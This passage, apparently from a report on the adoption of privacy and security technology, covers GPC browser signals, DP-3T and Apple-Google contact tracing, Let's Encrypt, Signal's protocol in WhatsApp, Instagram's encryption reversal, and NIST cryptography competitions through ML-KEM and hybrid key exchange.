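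The timing suggests that a legal duty isn't enough. Hils and colleagues found that fewer than ten websites had adopted GPC by February 2021, though the duty had begun in California only a month earlier. Low odds of punishment may explain much of the later non-compliance. A company that sees a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of paying $1.2 million has an expected cost of $1,200 a year, before legal fees and bad publicity. It could easily earn more than that from the data.

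California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires every desktop and mobile browser to include the opt-out signal by January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Browser makers previously had no duty to offer it. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) explains that users must be able to find and configure the setting easily, but the law doesn't require browsers to turn it on. Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found many of these confirmations so confusing that he wondered whether the confusion was deliberate.

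### DP-3T and the two people on a train

In early 2020 governments wanted phones to warn people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Phones can detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio, but a government that collected records of these encounters would know who had met whom. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich in Switzerland, with colleagues at several other European universities, designed a way to avoid this, usually called DP-3T. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso et al., 2020) describes the design.

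Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit opposite each other on a train from 8:00 to 8:30 on Monday. The simplest version of DP-3T works as follows.

1. Anna's phone holds a secret random key for Monday, $K_1$. Each night it computes the next day's key as $K_{t+1} = H(K_t)$, where $H$ is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. From $K_1$ the phone derives 96 random-looking identifiers, one for each 15 minutes of the day, and broadcasts them in random order. Ben's phone hears two of them and stores them with the date and the signal strength.
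3. On Thursday Anna tests positive. If she may have been infectious since Monday, her phone uploads $K_1$ and Monday's date, with her permission. It then picks a new, unrelated key, so nobody can use the old one to follow her later.
4. Ben's phone downloads $K_1$, computes the keys for Tuesday to Thursday, and derives all $4 \times 96 = 384$ identifiers. It finds the two that it stored on Monday.
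5. If the signal was strong enough for long enough, the phone warns Ben.

The server receives Anna's key but no record that she met Ben. In a typical centralised design, Anna's phone would instead upload the identifiers it had received, and the server would match two of them to Ben's phone.

DP-3T's designers called this version "low-cost" because each patient adds only one key to the download. With 32-byte keys, the download for 10,000 patients is about 320 kilobytes. But once Anna uploads $K_1$, that single key lets anybody who has placed Bluetooth receivers around the city link their recordings of her phone from those days. A later version of DP-3T made such linking much harder but needed larger downloads.

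### Did DP-3T shape Apple and Google's system?

On April 10, 2020, Apple and Google announced a joint system for iPhones and Android phones, later named Exposure Notification.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1 | A larger European project, PEPP-PT, goes public, with DP-3T's researchers among its members |
| April 3 | DP-3T's team publishes its first white paper |
| April 10 | Apple and Google announce their system and publish draft specifications |
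| Later in April | DP-3T's partners leave PEPP-PT, where others favour a centralised design |
| April 24 | Apple and Google revise their cryptography |
| April 26 | Germany gives up its plan for a centralised app |
| May 20 | Apple and Google release the system to health authorities |

The companies' first draft used the same changing identifiers and the same matching on Ben's phone as DP-3T, but a phone derived each day's key from one permanent secret, so Anna would have uploaded four daily keys instead of one. DP-3T (2020) called the companies' proposal "very similar" to its own low-cost version, thanked them for the endorsement, and urged them to adopt its later privacy improvements.

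That is an outsider's own account, and the dates don't fit it well. Seven days is very little time for two rival companies to agree on a project and write specifications. Apple had also reportedly begun work in mid-March, so the white paper of April 3 can't have started the project. The paper could have influenced the details, as could earlier conversations, since the researchers had been working on contact tracing for weeks before they published. According to *DP-3T ~HACKnight 2020* (2020), neither company funded the researchers' project, but Troncoso had received a Google research award in 2019.

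By April 10, teams at American universities, including MIT and the University of Washington, had also published decentralised designs. Apple and Google would probably have built something decentralised even without DP-3T, because both had good reason to avoid helping governments collect lists of people's contacts. DP-3T's influence on governments is easier to show. Its team worked with the Swiss health authorities and developers on SwissCovid, one of the first apps to use Apple and Google's system.

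### Control of Bluetooth

Apple restricts how ordinary apps can use Bluetooth while an iPhone is locked or its owner is using another app. This saves battery power and makes it harder for apps to track people, but a contact-tracing app has to work at those times. Apple and Google lifted the restriction only for official apps that used their system, which checked on the phone itself whether its owner had been near an infected person. The system gave health authorities no list of contacts, and the companies didn't let these apps collect location data.

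A government could still build a centralised app, but it would work badly on iPhones. France publicly asked Apple to lift the restriction, but Apple did not. Britain tried its own centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020 and found that it detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. In June the government switched to the Apple-Google system, and on September 24 it launched the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales.

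One can reasonably object to two companies overruling elected governments on public health. Officials had wanted central data partly to see where infections were happening. The companies later offered some statistics protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals, but these could not replace a record of contacts. But the fear that central data would be misused was realistic. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could obtain data from its contact-tracing app for criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances.

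This case shows how much a gatekeeper can do when it controls the part that provides the protection. The companies also gave up very little, since they had no income from contact tracing to lose. The pandemic also made it hard for them to do nothing.

### The health effect

Researchers can't observe an infection that didn't happen, so they estimate it from the warnings that the app sent. In simplified form,

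$$\text{cases averted} = N \times p \times f \times q \times m,$$

where $N$ is the number of people warned, $p$ is the share who were infected, $f$ is the fraction of their onward infections still to come, $q$ is the share of those that caution prevents, and $m$ is the number of cases in each chain of infection that stops. This assumes that each infected person would have infected one other. With invented numbers, 1,000 warnings might reach 60 infected people. If half of their 60 onward infections were still to come and caution prevented half of those, the app would stop 15 chains. At four cases per chain, that is 60 cases averted. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, used a model of this kind for Canada.

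*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* gives the best estimate for a large country, and it also allows for people who would have discovered their infection some other way. It estimates that the app's warnings averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths in the first year. The plausible range for deaths is wide, from 4,600 to 13,000, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much people changed their behaviour after a warning.

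An earlier analysis by Wymant and colleagues used both a model and a comparison of areas with higher and lower app uptake. According to *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, each extra percentage point of uptake reduced infections by 0.8% in the model and 2.3% in the comparison. The comparison is useful support because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people reacted to warnings, though people in high-uptake areas may have been more careful anyway.

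These estimates compare having the app with having no app. A centralised app with full access to Bluetooth might have prevented as many deaths, or more if officials had used the data well, or fewer if people had trusted it less.

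## Web and message encryption after 2013: Let's Encrypt and Signal

Contact-tracing apps ran in the background once installed, but encrypted email required people to understand how it worked, and few did. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program with strong encryption. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. A sender writing to five people therefore needs five public keys.

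In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary people could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface for its time. They recruited 12 experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Participants had the manual, and an experimenter played the colleagues by email, for example by complaining about messages they couldn't decrypt.

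Only four of the 12 sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message. Seven encrypted messages with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read them, and two of them corrected the mistake in time. Another participant made new key pairs for the colleagues. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted it automatically.

Twelve people is a small sample, and the experimenters complicated the task by giving one colleague an older type of key. But the participants knew they were supposed to encrypt and got hints when they went wrong, so people at home would probably have done worse. Whitten and Tygar noted that security is usually a secondary goal, since people sit down to send email, not to manage keys.

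Better software didn't solve the problem. In a 2015 experiment with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program for webmail, nine of ten pairs of participants failed to exchange encrypted email. BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine had exchanged public keys, and quoted a participant who said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." The problem was probably that people had to handle keys at all. PGP also didn't benefit anyone who adopted it alone, because they couldn't send encrypted email to people who didn't use it.

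### What a certificate does

Netscape introduced HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, in the mid-1990s, but 55–70% of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. The difficulty was getting a certificate. Speed was no longer an obstacle, because encryption slowed a typical modern server by a negligible amount.

When a browser connects to example.com, the server sends its public key. An attacker on the same network could send a different key, read everything the visitor types, and pass it on to the real site. A certificate prevents this. It is a statement that a particular public key belongs to example.com, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have chosen to trust.

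In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year to certify a single domain. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. Certificates were also difficult to set up and maintain. The owner had to choose a product, generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain and reconfigure the server, then repeat this every year or so. Installation alone often took more than an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about 20% of owners let theirs lapse.

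Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that charges nothing and does everything automatically, through a protocol called ACME. The owner of example.com installs a program such as Certbot, and the rest goes like this:

1. Certbot creates a key pair for an account and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt.
2. It requests a certificate for example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random token.
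4. Certbot puts a file containing the token at an agreed address on example.com.
5. Let's Encrypt downloads the file. Only someone who controls the site should have been able to put it there.
6. Certbot sends the public key that the site will use, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.
7. Certbot installs the certificate, and requests a new one before the old one expires.

Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage sites to automate renewal. Automatic renewal seems to work. Among popular sites, 2.2% of those using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all those using HTTPS.

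Step 5 is the weak point, because Let's Encrypt has to download the file over an unprotected connection. An attacker who diverts the site's traffic, for instance with a false BGP route, can supply the file and get a certificate for someone else's domain. Since 2020, Let's Encrypt has made this harder by checking from several networks at once.

### How a nonprofit became a certificate authority

In 2012, Alex Halderman's group at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, were designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically. Around the same time, a Mozilla team led by Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla wanted to create a free, automated certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. Mozilla makes a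 browser, so the founders weren't complete outsiders, but they didn't control the websites that would have to adopt HTTPS.

Browsers also had to trust the new authority. Even if every browser maker had approved it immediately, people with older phones might not have received the update for years. ISRG looked into buying an authority that browsers already trusted, for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed in October 2014 to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates, and nearly every browser accepted them when the service opened to the public in December 2015.

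Compatibility seems to have been essential, because other free designs lacked it and failed. DANE, which became a standard in 2012, lets a domain owner publish the site's key in DNS records signed with DNSSEC. Browsers would have had to support it before sites gained anything, and no major browser did. Eckersley had proposed another system, Sovereign Keys, in 2011, but it stalled for the same reason. He then helped build Let's Encrypt, which issued ordinary certificates.

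Let's Encrypt grew very quickly on a small budget. According to Changelog's *Securing the web with Let's Encrypt*, it had issued 100 million certificates by June 2017 and a billion about two and a half years later. By January 2019 the total was 538 million, and its certificates in use outnumbered those of all other authorities combined. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day. Its operator, ISRG, spent about $3.0 million in 2018, or about one cent per certificate at the pace of 2017 and 2018, and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019.

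Much of the growth came from web-hosting companies, which acted as gatekeepers for their customers. By 2019, about 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Unified Layer, a subsidiary of a large hosting group, hosted nearly 34 million of the sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of those that Aas and colleagues could reach. Hosting companies would have struggled to do this if they had to pay for each certificate. Visitors could also see whether a site had HTTPS, which gave hosting companies a reason to offer it that domain sellers never had with DNSSEC.

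### Snowden, search rankings and browser warnings

Encrypted page loads rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after the first Let's Encrypt certificate, according to ISRG (2019). It is tempting to credit Let's Encrypt with most of that, but people spend much of their time on a few big websites, which mostly bought certificates elsewhere. In September 2019 Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.7% of the new secure connections made by people testing early versions of Firefox. If page loads followed the same pattern, then Let's Encrypt directly accounted for

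$$0.037 \times 80 \approx 3$$

of the 41 percentage points. This is a rough figure, since one page can require many connections.

Let's Encrypt has a much larger role when each website counts equally, regardless of its traffic. Of the active HTTPS names that Aas and colleagues found, 58% used it. They also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The table gives the dates of outside events, which help to separate their effects.

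| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | – | Snowden disclosures (June 2013); Google favours HTTPS in search results (August 2014) |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | Chrome warns about unencrypted pages that request passwords |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | Chrome also warns when people type into other unencrypted pages |
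| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | Chrome marks every unencrypted page "Not secure" |

Nearly 6,000 of these sites added HTTPS before January 2016, when almost none used Let's Encrypt, so owners already had other reasons to switch. Google's decision to rank HTTPS sites higher may have contributed, although Google said at the time that the change affected fewer than 1% of searches. Over the next 13 months, with free certificates available, the number of sites without HTTPS fell by only about 600 a month. It then fell by almost 1,700 a month when Chrome's warnings began to spread.

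This timing suggests that the warnings mattered a lot for popular sites, though hosting companies were also adding Let's Encrypt during those months. Three-quarters of the long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had previously used certificates from another authority, so for them Let's Encrypt was mainly a cheaper supplier. The warnings and the free certificates probably reinforced each other. Google could hardly have marked every small unencrypted site as insecure if each owner had needed $178 and an afternoon to fix the problem.

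The most obvious event that could have pushed companies to adopt encryption came in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic. The disclosures made encryption more popular, and The Next Web (2014) named them as the main cause of a recent rise in interest. They plausibly also made companies more willing to pay for projects like Let's Encrypt, but they can't have started Let's Encrypt itself, because its founders had joined forces a month earlier.

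Email shows the limits of this explanation. The disclosures gave people just as much reason to encrypt email, and Google announced a PGP extension for Chrome in June 2014 but never released a finished version. A forcing event can make people want protection without making a difficult design easier to use.

### The double ratchet

Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the programmer Moxie Marlinspike, had been developing encryption for text messages since about 2011. Its app, later called Signal, managed encryption keys for its users, which Whitten and Tygar's participants had failed to do themselves. Each phone uploads public keys to a server in advance, and other phones fetch them automatically, so Anna can write to Ben even if his phone is off.

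The two phones use these keys to agree on a first shared secret. Marlinspike and the cryptographer Trevor Perrin then designed a way to keep changing the keys. It is called the double ratchet because, like a ratchet, it turns in only one direction. It uses a one-way function $H$, as DP-3T did to derive its daily keys.

1. Anna's phone holds a chain key $C_n$. To send a message it computes a message key $M_n = H(C_n, 1)$ and the next chain key $C_{n+1} = H(C_n, 2)$.
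2. It encrypts the message with $M_n$, then deletes $M_n$ and $C_n$. Ben's phone makes the same calculation, decrypts the message and deletes the same keys.
3. When Ben replies, his phone picks a new private number $b$ and sends $g^b$ with the reply. Nobody can feasibly work out $b$ from $g^b$ in the kind of arithmetic the phones use. Anna's latest private number is $a$, and she has already sent $g^a$, so both phones can compute

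$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b.$$

4. Both phones mix this new secret into the old one and start a new chain of keys. When Anna answers, her phone picks a new $a$, and so on.

Suppose a thief copies all the keys on Anna's phone on Tuesday. The thief may have recorded Monday's encrypted messages, but can't run $H$ backwards to get the keys for them. (Any messages that Anna hasn't deleted are still readable on the phone.) With steps 1 and 2 alone, the thief could compute every later key. The new private numbers prevent this. Once Anna's phone picks one the thief hasn't seen, the thief can't compute the keys in the next chain without also intercepting and altering the messages.

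In exchange for this convenience, people have to trust the server to give them the right public keys. A dishonest server could supply its own key and read the messages. Two users can rule this out by comparing a 60-digit code, but most people probably never do.

### How WhatsApp adopted the protocol

Writing as moxie0 (2014), Marlinspike announced a partnership with WhatsApp that November in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption*. End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, which excludes the company that carries the messages. WhatsApp then had 600 million users, according to Fortune's *Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp gets a security boost* (2014), and Facebook had agreed in February to buy it for $19 billion.

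Engineers from both organisations had worked on the integration together for half a year when they announced it. They began with ordinary text messages on Android. Marlinspike singled out WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton and the company's engineering team for praise. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, April 2016) reported that the protocol covered chats, group chats, attachments and calls on seven kinds of phone, including old Nokias and BlackBerrys.

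People with old versions of WhatsApp could still exchange unencrypted messages during the switch to encryption. But once Anna's app had detected that Ben's could encrypt everything, it would not send him anything unencrypted, even if his app later seemed to be an older version. This stopped an attacker from switching off the encryption by pretending that Ben's phone didn't support it.

WhatsApp gave more than a billion people end-to-end encryption by default, without requiring them to understand keys. The EFF wrote that hundreds of millions were using it for the first time. WhatsApp avoided the critical-mass problem that PGP had faced because it supplied the app at both ends of every conversation and could update both.

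The evidence that the outside design caused the change is unusually good, because WhatsApp acknowledged the protocol in its own technical paper. It is less clear whether WhatsApp would have encrypted messages anyway. Apple had offered end-to-end encryption in iMessage since 2011. WhatsApp's other founder, Jan Koum, grew up in Soviet Ukraine and wrote that private communication mattered to him personally. Tom's Hardware's *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption* gives this as the probable reason he went ahead despite Facebook's ownership. Without Open Whisper Systems, WhatsApp might have used a weaker design or taken longer.

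End-to-end encryption gave WhatsApp a feature to advertise and a simple answer to governments that demanded the content of messages. *WhatsApp messages get end-to-end encryption* (2014) pointed out that the company could also benefit from Snowden's recommendation of Open Whisper Systems' tools. Unlike the advertising networks that ignored Do Not Track, WhatsApp had little income to lose, because it didn't sell advertising based on what people wrote.

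Even with end-to-end encryption, WhatsApp could still see users' phone numbers, who wrote to whom and when, and who belonged to which groups. Many people also backed up their chats with Apple or Google, and WhatsApp didn't offer end-to-end encryption for those backups until 2021, and then only as an option. Signal collects much less data. When a US grand jury demanded records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected.

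Facebook Messenger also added the Signal protocol as an option in 2016 and made it the default for personal chats in 2023. Skype offered it as an option in 2018. Google later used it in its standard Android texting app, where it became the default for one-to-one chats when both people had the app's newer features turned on.

### Published designs and running services

Engineers published at least three protocols for automatic certificate management between 2005 and 2013, but those assumed that the website and the certificate authority already had a relationship, such as a shared password. ACME, the protocol Let's Encrypt uses, became an internet standard only in 2019, after Let's Encrypt had issued hundreds of millions of certificates with it. If Let's Encrypt's founders had only published ACME, they would have needed the existing authorities to adopt a system whose main attraction was that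 websites would no longer need to pay them. Those authorities' prices had stayed the same or risen by 2019.

ISRG ran the service, which included work no website owner could have done alone, such as passing security audits and keeping staff on call day and night. It could also correct mistakes quickly. In January 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén showed that one of Let's Encrypt's methods for checking who controlled a domain was unsafe on many shared servers. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately, then allowed it again only for a few providers that weren't vulnerable, and eventually replaced it.

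The disadvantage of a service is that it needs money for as long as it exists. Companies supplied 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018. If they had stopped paying, a large part of the web would have had to find new certificates within 90 days.

Open Whisper Systems supplied engineers to WhatsApp, which had an engineering team and a founder who supported the work. BBN had tried something similar with S-BGP, but had nobody inside a network to work with. Outside engineers may therefore be most useful when someone inside the company has the authority to let them do the work.

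Publishing the design had some effect by itself. In April 2016, the messaging company Viber introduced encryption that it said used the same ideas as the double ratchet, but it wrote the code from scratch. WhatsApp had finished its integration two weeks earlier, so Viber could already see that the idea worked at a very large scale.

### Instagram's reversal

Within days of each other in May 2026, Apple extended end-to-end encryption and Meta, Facebook's parent company, withdrew it. Apple released an iPhone update that encrypts chats between its Messages app and Google's by default, if the phone carrier supports it (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). These chats use a newer open standard, not Signal's protocol. On May 8, Meta ended end-to-end encryption on Instagram.

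Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed the company to private, encrypted messaging in 2019, and a 2022 paper described plans to make it the default on both Messenger and Instagram. Instagram only ever offered it as an option. When Meta withdrew that option, it told 9to5Google that "very few people were opting in" and recommended WhatsApp instead. The low uptake is weak evidence of what users wanted, because turning encryption on took four steps that few people knew about, and the option was available only in some regions. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, asked Meta to reverse the decision.

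In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) sets out other possible motives for Meta. An American law that took effect on May 19 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Meta had also disclosed that what people say to its AI tools in private conversations may influence the adverts they see. Sifaoui doesn't claim to know which of these mattered.

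Meta also faced legal pressure over child safety. New Mexico sued the company, arguing among other things that encrypting messages harmed children. According to Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026), a jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge added $567 million in August 2026. Those sums cover the whole case, not just encryption. Meta's internal analysis projected that default end-to-end encryption could cut its reports of child abuse to the US clearing house by around 65%. Losing those reports is a real drawback of the design, and it mainly harms people other than the company or its adult users.

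Sifaoui argues that an optional feature is easy to remove because hardly anyone uses it, while removing WhatsApp's default encryption would not be politically viable. Apple's experience in Britain fits this argument. In February 2025, after a secret government order, Apple stopped offering new British users its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups but kept the default encryption in iMessage. Companies may also leave a feature optional because they were never very committed to it. If so, making it the default would protect it less than these examples suggest. Meta still hasn't extended end-to-end encryption to group chats on Messenger, as the EFF noted in May 2026.

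## New cryptographic algorithms, 1997 to 2026: adoption through public competitions

Open Whisper Systems built its messaging protocol largely from algorithms that cryptographers had studied for years, including AES and Curve25519. Persuading companies to use a new algorithm is harder, because few of them can judge whether it is secure. A weak cipher's output can look as random as a strong one's. The best evidence of security is usually that capable people have tried to break the algorithm and failed, but such people have little reason to spend months on a stranger's design.

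The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives companies a reason to adopt outsiders' algorithms by holding open competitions. It publishes its requirements and judging criteria, and anyone in the world can enter. Entrants publish their designs in full and try to break each other's, while NIST eliminates entries over several rounds. The winner becomes a federal standard, so companies that sell to the government have to support it. An outsider who wins doesn't need to get each company's attention or persuade it that adoption is worthwhile.

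### AES

In January 1997 NIST began looking for a replacement for DES, a cipher from the 1970s with 56-bit keys. The following year the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another. NIST wanted keys of at least 128 bits, which multiply the work of such a search by at least $2^{72}$.

NIST accepted 15 entries. Rivals found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the same conference where its designers presented it. IBM and RSA Laboratories had designs among the five finalists, but in October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Daemen worked for a payment-card company and Rijmen for the University of Leuven. Their cipher, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), puts 16 bytes of data into a four-by-four grid and scrambles them in 10 to 14 rounds. A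 typical round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and adds part of the key.

Serpent, another finalist from academic cryptographers, used 32 rounds and ran at roughly a third of Rijndael's speed on ordinary PCs. NIST thought Serpent had a larger security margin, but judged both secure enough and preferred Rijndael partly because it was faster.

AES spread far beyond the US government, and Intel began selling processors with special instructions for it in 2010. Its security has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds, but the attack does not affect any system in use.

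Winning a competition doesn't always lead to wide use. In 2012 NIST chose Keccak, by a team that included Daemen, as SHA-3, a new hash function standard. NIST had started the competition because researchers had found weaknesses in SHA-1 and feared that its successor, SHA-2, would share them. But nobody broke SHA-2, NIST continued to allow it, and most software still uses it. Unlike DES, SHA-2 had not become dangerous to keep, which supports the forcing-event condition.

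### Dual EC and Curve25519

NIST approves some standards without a competition, as it did in 2006 with Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual EC uses two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. There is a way to add such points, and $sP$ means $P$ added to itself $s$ times. Computing $sP$ from $s$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to do the reverse on a well-chosen curve. When the generator's secret state is $s$, it takes its output from $sQ$ and its next state from $sP$. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

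$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

so that person can turn an output into the next state and predict everything that follows. (The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.)

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007 but couldn't show that anyone knew $d$. In September 2013 newspapers drawing on Snowden's documents reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, and suspicion fell on Dual EC. That month NIST advised people to stop using it, and later withdrew it.

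Daniel Bernstein, an American mathematician, had published Curve25519 in 2006 without entering any competition. It is the curve

$$y^2 = x^3 + 486662x^2 + x$$

with arithmetic modulo $2^{255}-19$. Bernstein explained his choice of each number. For example, 486662 was the smallest value that met his published requirements. The NSA had generated P-256, the usual government-backed curve, from a starting number that it never explained.

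Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, wrote in September 2013 that he no longer trusted the constants in the government's curves. But P-256, one of those curves, is separate from Dual EC, and nobody has shown that P-256 contains a back door. OpenSSH made Curve25519 its preferred method of key exchange in January 2014, and the major browsers later adopted it.

The loss of trust in 2013 seems to have helped Curve25519 spread. Curve25519 was fast and comparatively easy to program safely, so it might have spread without the scandal, but it had been adopted much less in the previous seven years despite having the same advantages. Existing protocols could also add it as an option without dropping P-256. An algorithm can therefore succeed without a competition if it has an obvious side benefit and people have lost trust in the official alternative.

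### From NewHope to ML-KEM

A large quantum computer could break both curves with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a computer, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged a move from RSA, an older method, to elliptic curves. In 2015 the agency advised those who hadn't moved to save their money for quantum-resistant algorithms. NIST then began a competition to find such algorithms.

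Erdem Alkim, Léo Ducas, Thomas Pöppelmann and Peter Schwabe, most of them academics, had published a candidate called NewHope in 2015. It hides a secret in equations that contain small errors. Kyber, which eventually won the competition, uses the same idea. In the toy version below, Ben sends Anna one secret bit using Kyber's modulus of 3,329.

1. Anna takes a public number $A = 1000$, a secret $s = 2$ and an error $e = 1$. She sends $t = As + e = 2001$.
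2. Ben picks three small secret numbers, $r = 3$, $f = -1$ and $g = 2$. He sends $u = Ar + f = 2999$. To send the bit 1, he also adds 1,665, about half the modulus, and sends $v = tr + g + 1665 = 7670 \equiv 1012$. To send 0, he would leave out the 1,665.
3. Anna computes $v - su = 1012 - 5998 \equiv 1672$. This is close to 1,665, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 would have meant 0.

The errors shift Anna's result by only 7, too little to confuse her. An attacker could easily guess $s$ here, but the version of Kyber that browsers use has 768 secret numbers. The errors prevent an attacker from solving the equations by ordinary algebra, and nobody knows another practical method, even for a quantum computer.

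With 768 secret numbers, $A$ becomes a table of $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ numbers. Kyber saves work by building the table from nine blocks with a regular pattern, so 2,304 numbers are enough to describe it. Cryptographers call the resulting mathematical object a structured lattice. FrodoKEM, another entry in the competition, used an unstructured lattice, which has no such pattern for attackers to exploit. But its public key was about 15,600 bytes at a similar security level, compared with Kyber's 1,184.

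Google tested NewHope before NIST had received any entries. In July 2016 it turned the algorithm on for some users of an experimental version of Chrome when they connected to certain Google servers. Google controlled both ends of these connections, so it could run the test without anyone else adopting NewHope. In November its engineers reported that the typical connection took one millisecond longer and the slowest 1% took 150 milliseconds longer. They found no unexpected obstacle. Google then ended the trial, as it had said it would, to avoid making NewHope a standard by accident.

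NIST accepted 69 entries in 2017 and eliminated NewHope in 2020. In July 2022 it chose Kyber, whose designers included Ducas and Schwabe, who had also designed NewHope, and employees of IBM and the chipmaker NXP. Like Serpent, FrodoKEM lost to a faster design with a thinner safety margin. NIST published Kyber, with small changes, as the standard ML-KEM in August 2024.

### How well competitions find weaknesses

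SIKE, a candidate with unusually small keys, stayed in the competition for nearly five years. A few weeks after NIST advanced it to a fourth round in 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the University of Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. In *The state of the post-quantum Internet*, Westerbaan (2024) calls the attack "catastrophic".

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

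Both cases were arguably successes for open review, because neither scheme had become a standard. But if experts can miss a fatal flaw for nearly five years, a standardized algorithm that has survived for eight may still have one. A company that adopts an outsider's design also adopts any such flaw.

### Hybrid key exchange

Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. Its collapse didn't expose those connections, because the companies had combined it with Curve25519. In such a hybrid, the browser and server carry out both key exchanges and derive the encryption key from the two results,

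$$K = H(K_{\text{old}}, K_{\text{new}}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. An attacker needs both inputs to compute $K$.

| What happens | Curve25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a large quantum computer | Readable | Protected | Protected |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM | Protected | Readable | Protected |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in Curve25519 | Readable | Protected | Protected |
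| Someone can break both | Readable | Readable | Readable |

A company can try a new algorithm in a hybrid if it trusts the old algorithm, which it already uses, and the code that combines the two. It doesn't need to trust the new algorithm. In Rogers's terms, a hybrid gives a new algorithm high trialability.

The main drawback of the extra protection is the bandwidth it uses. A Curve25519 message is 32 bytes in each direction, according to *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025). The standard hybrid adds 1,184 bytes from the browser and 1,088 from the server, or 2,272 in all. ML-KEM's calculations are faster than Curve25519's. Red Sift's *Post quantum key establishment ten years later* reports that Google measured a median slowdown of 4% in 2024 for the exchange that opens a connection.

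The larger first message often no longer fits in one network packet, and some old software can't handle that. In scans of the servers behind Cloudflare's network, Ahmad found that about 0.34% were incompatible. Across millions of servers, that means thousands of failures that somebody has to track down.

### Adoption on the web

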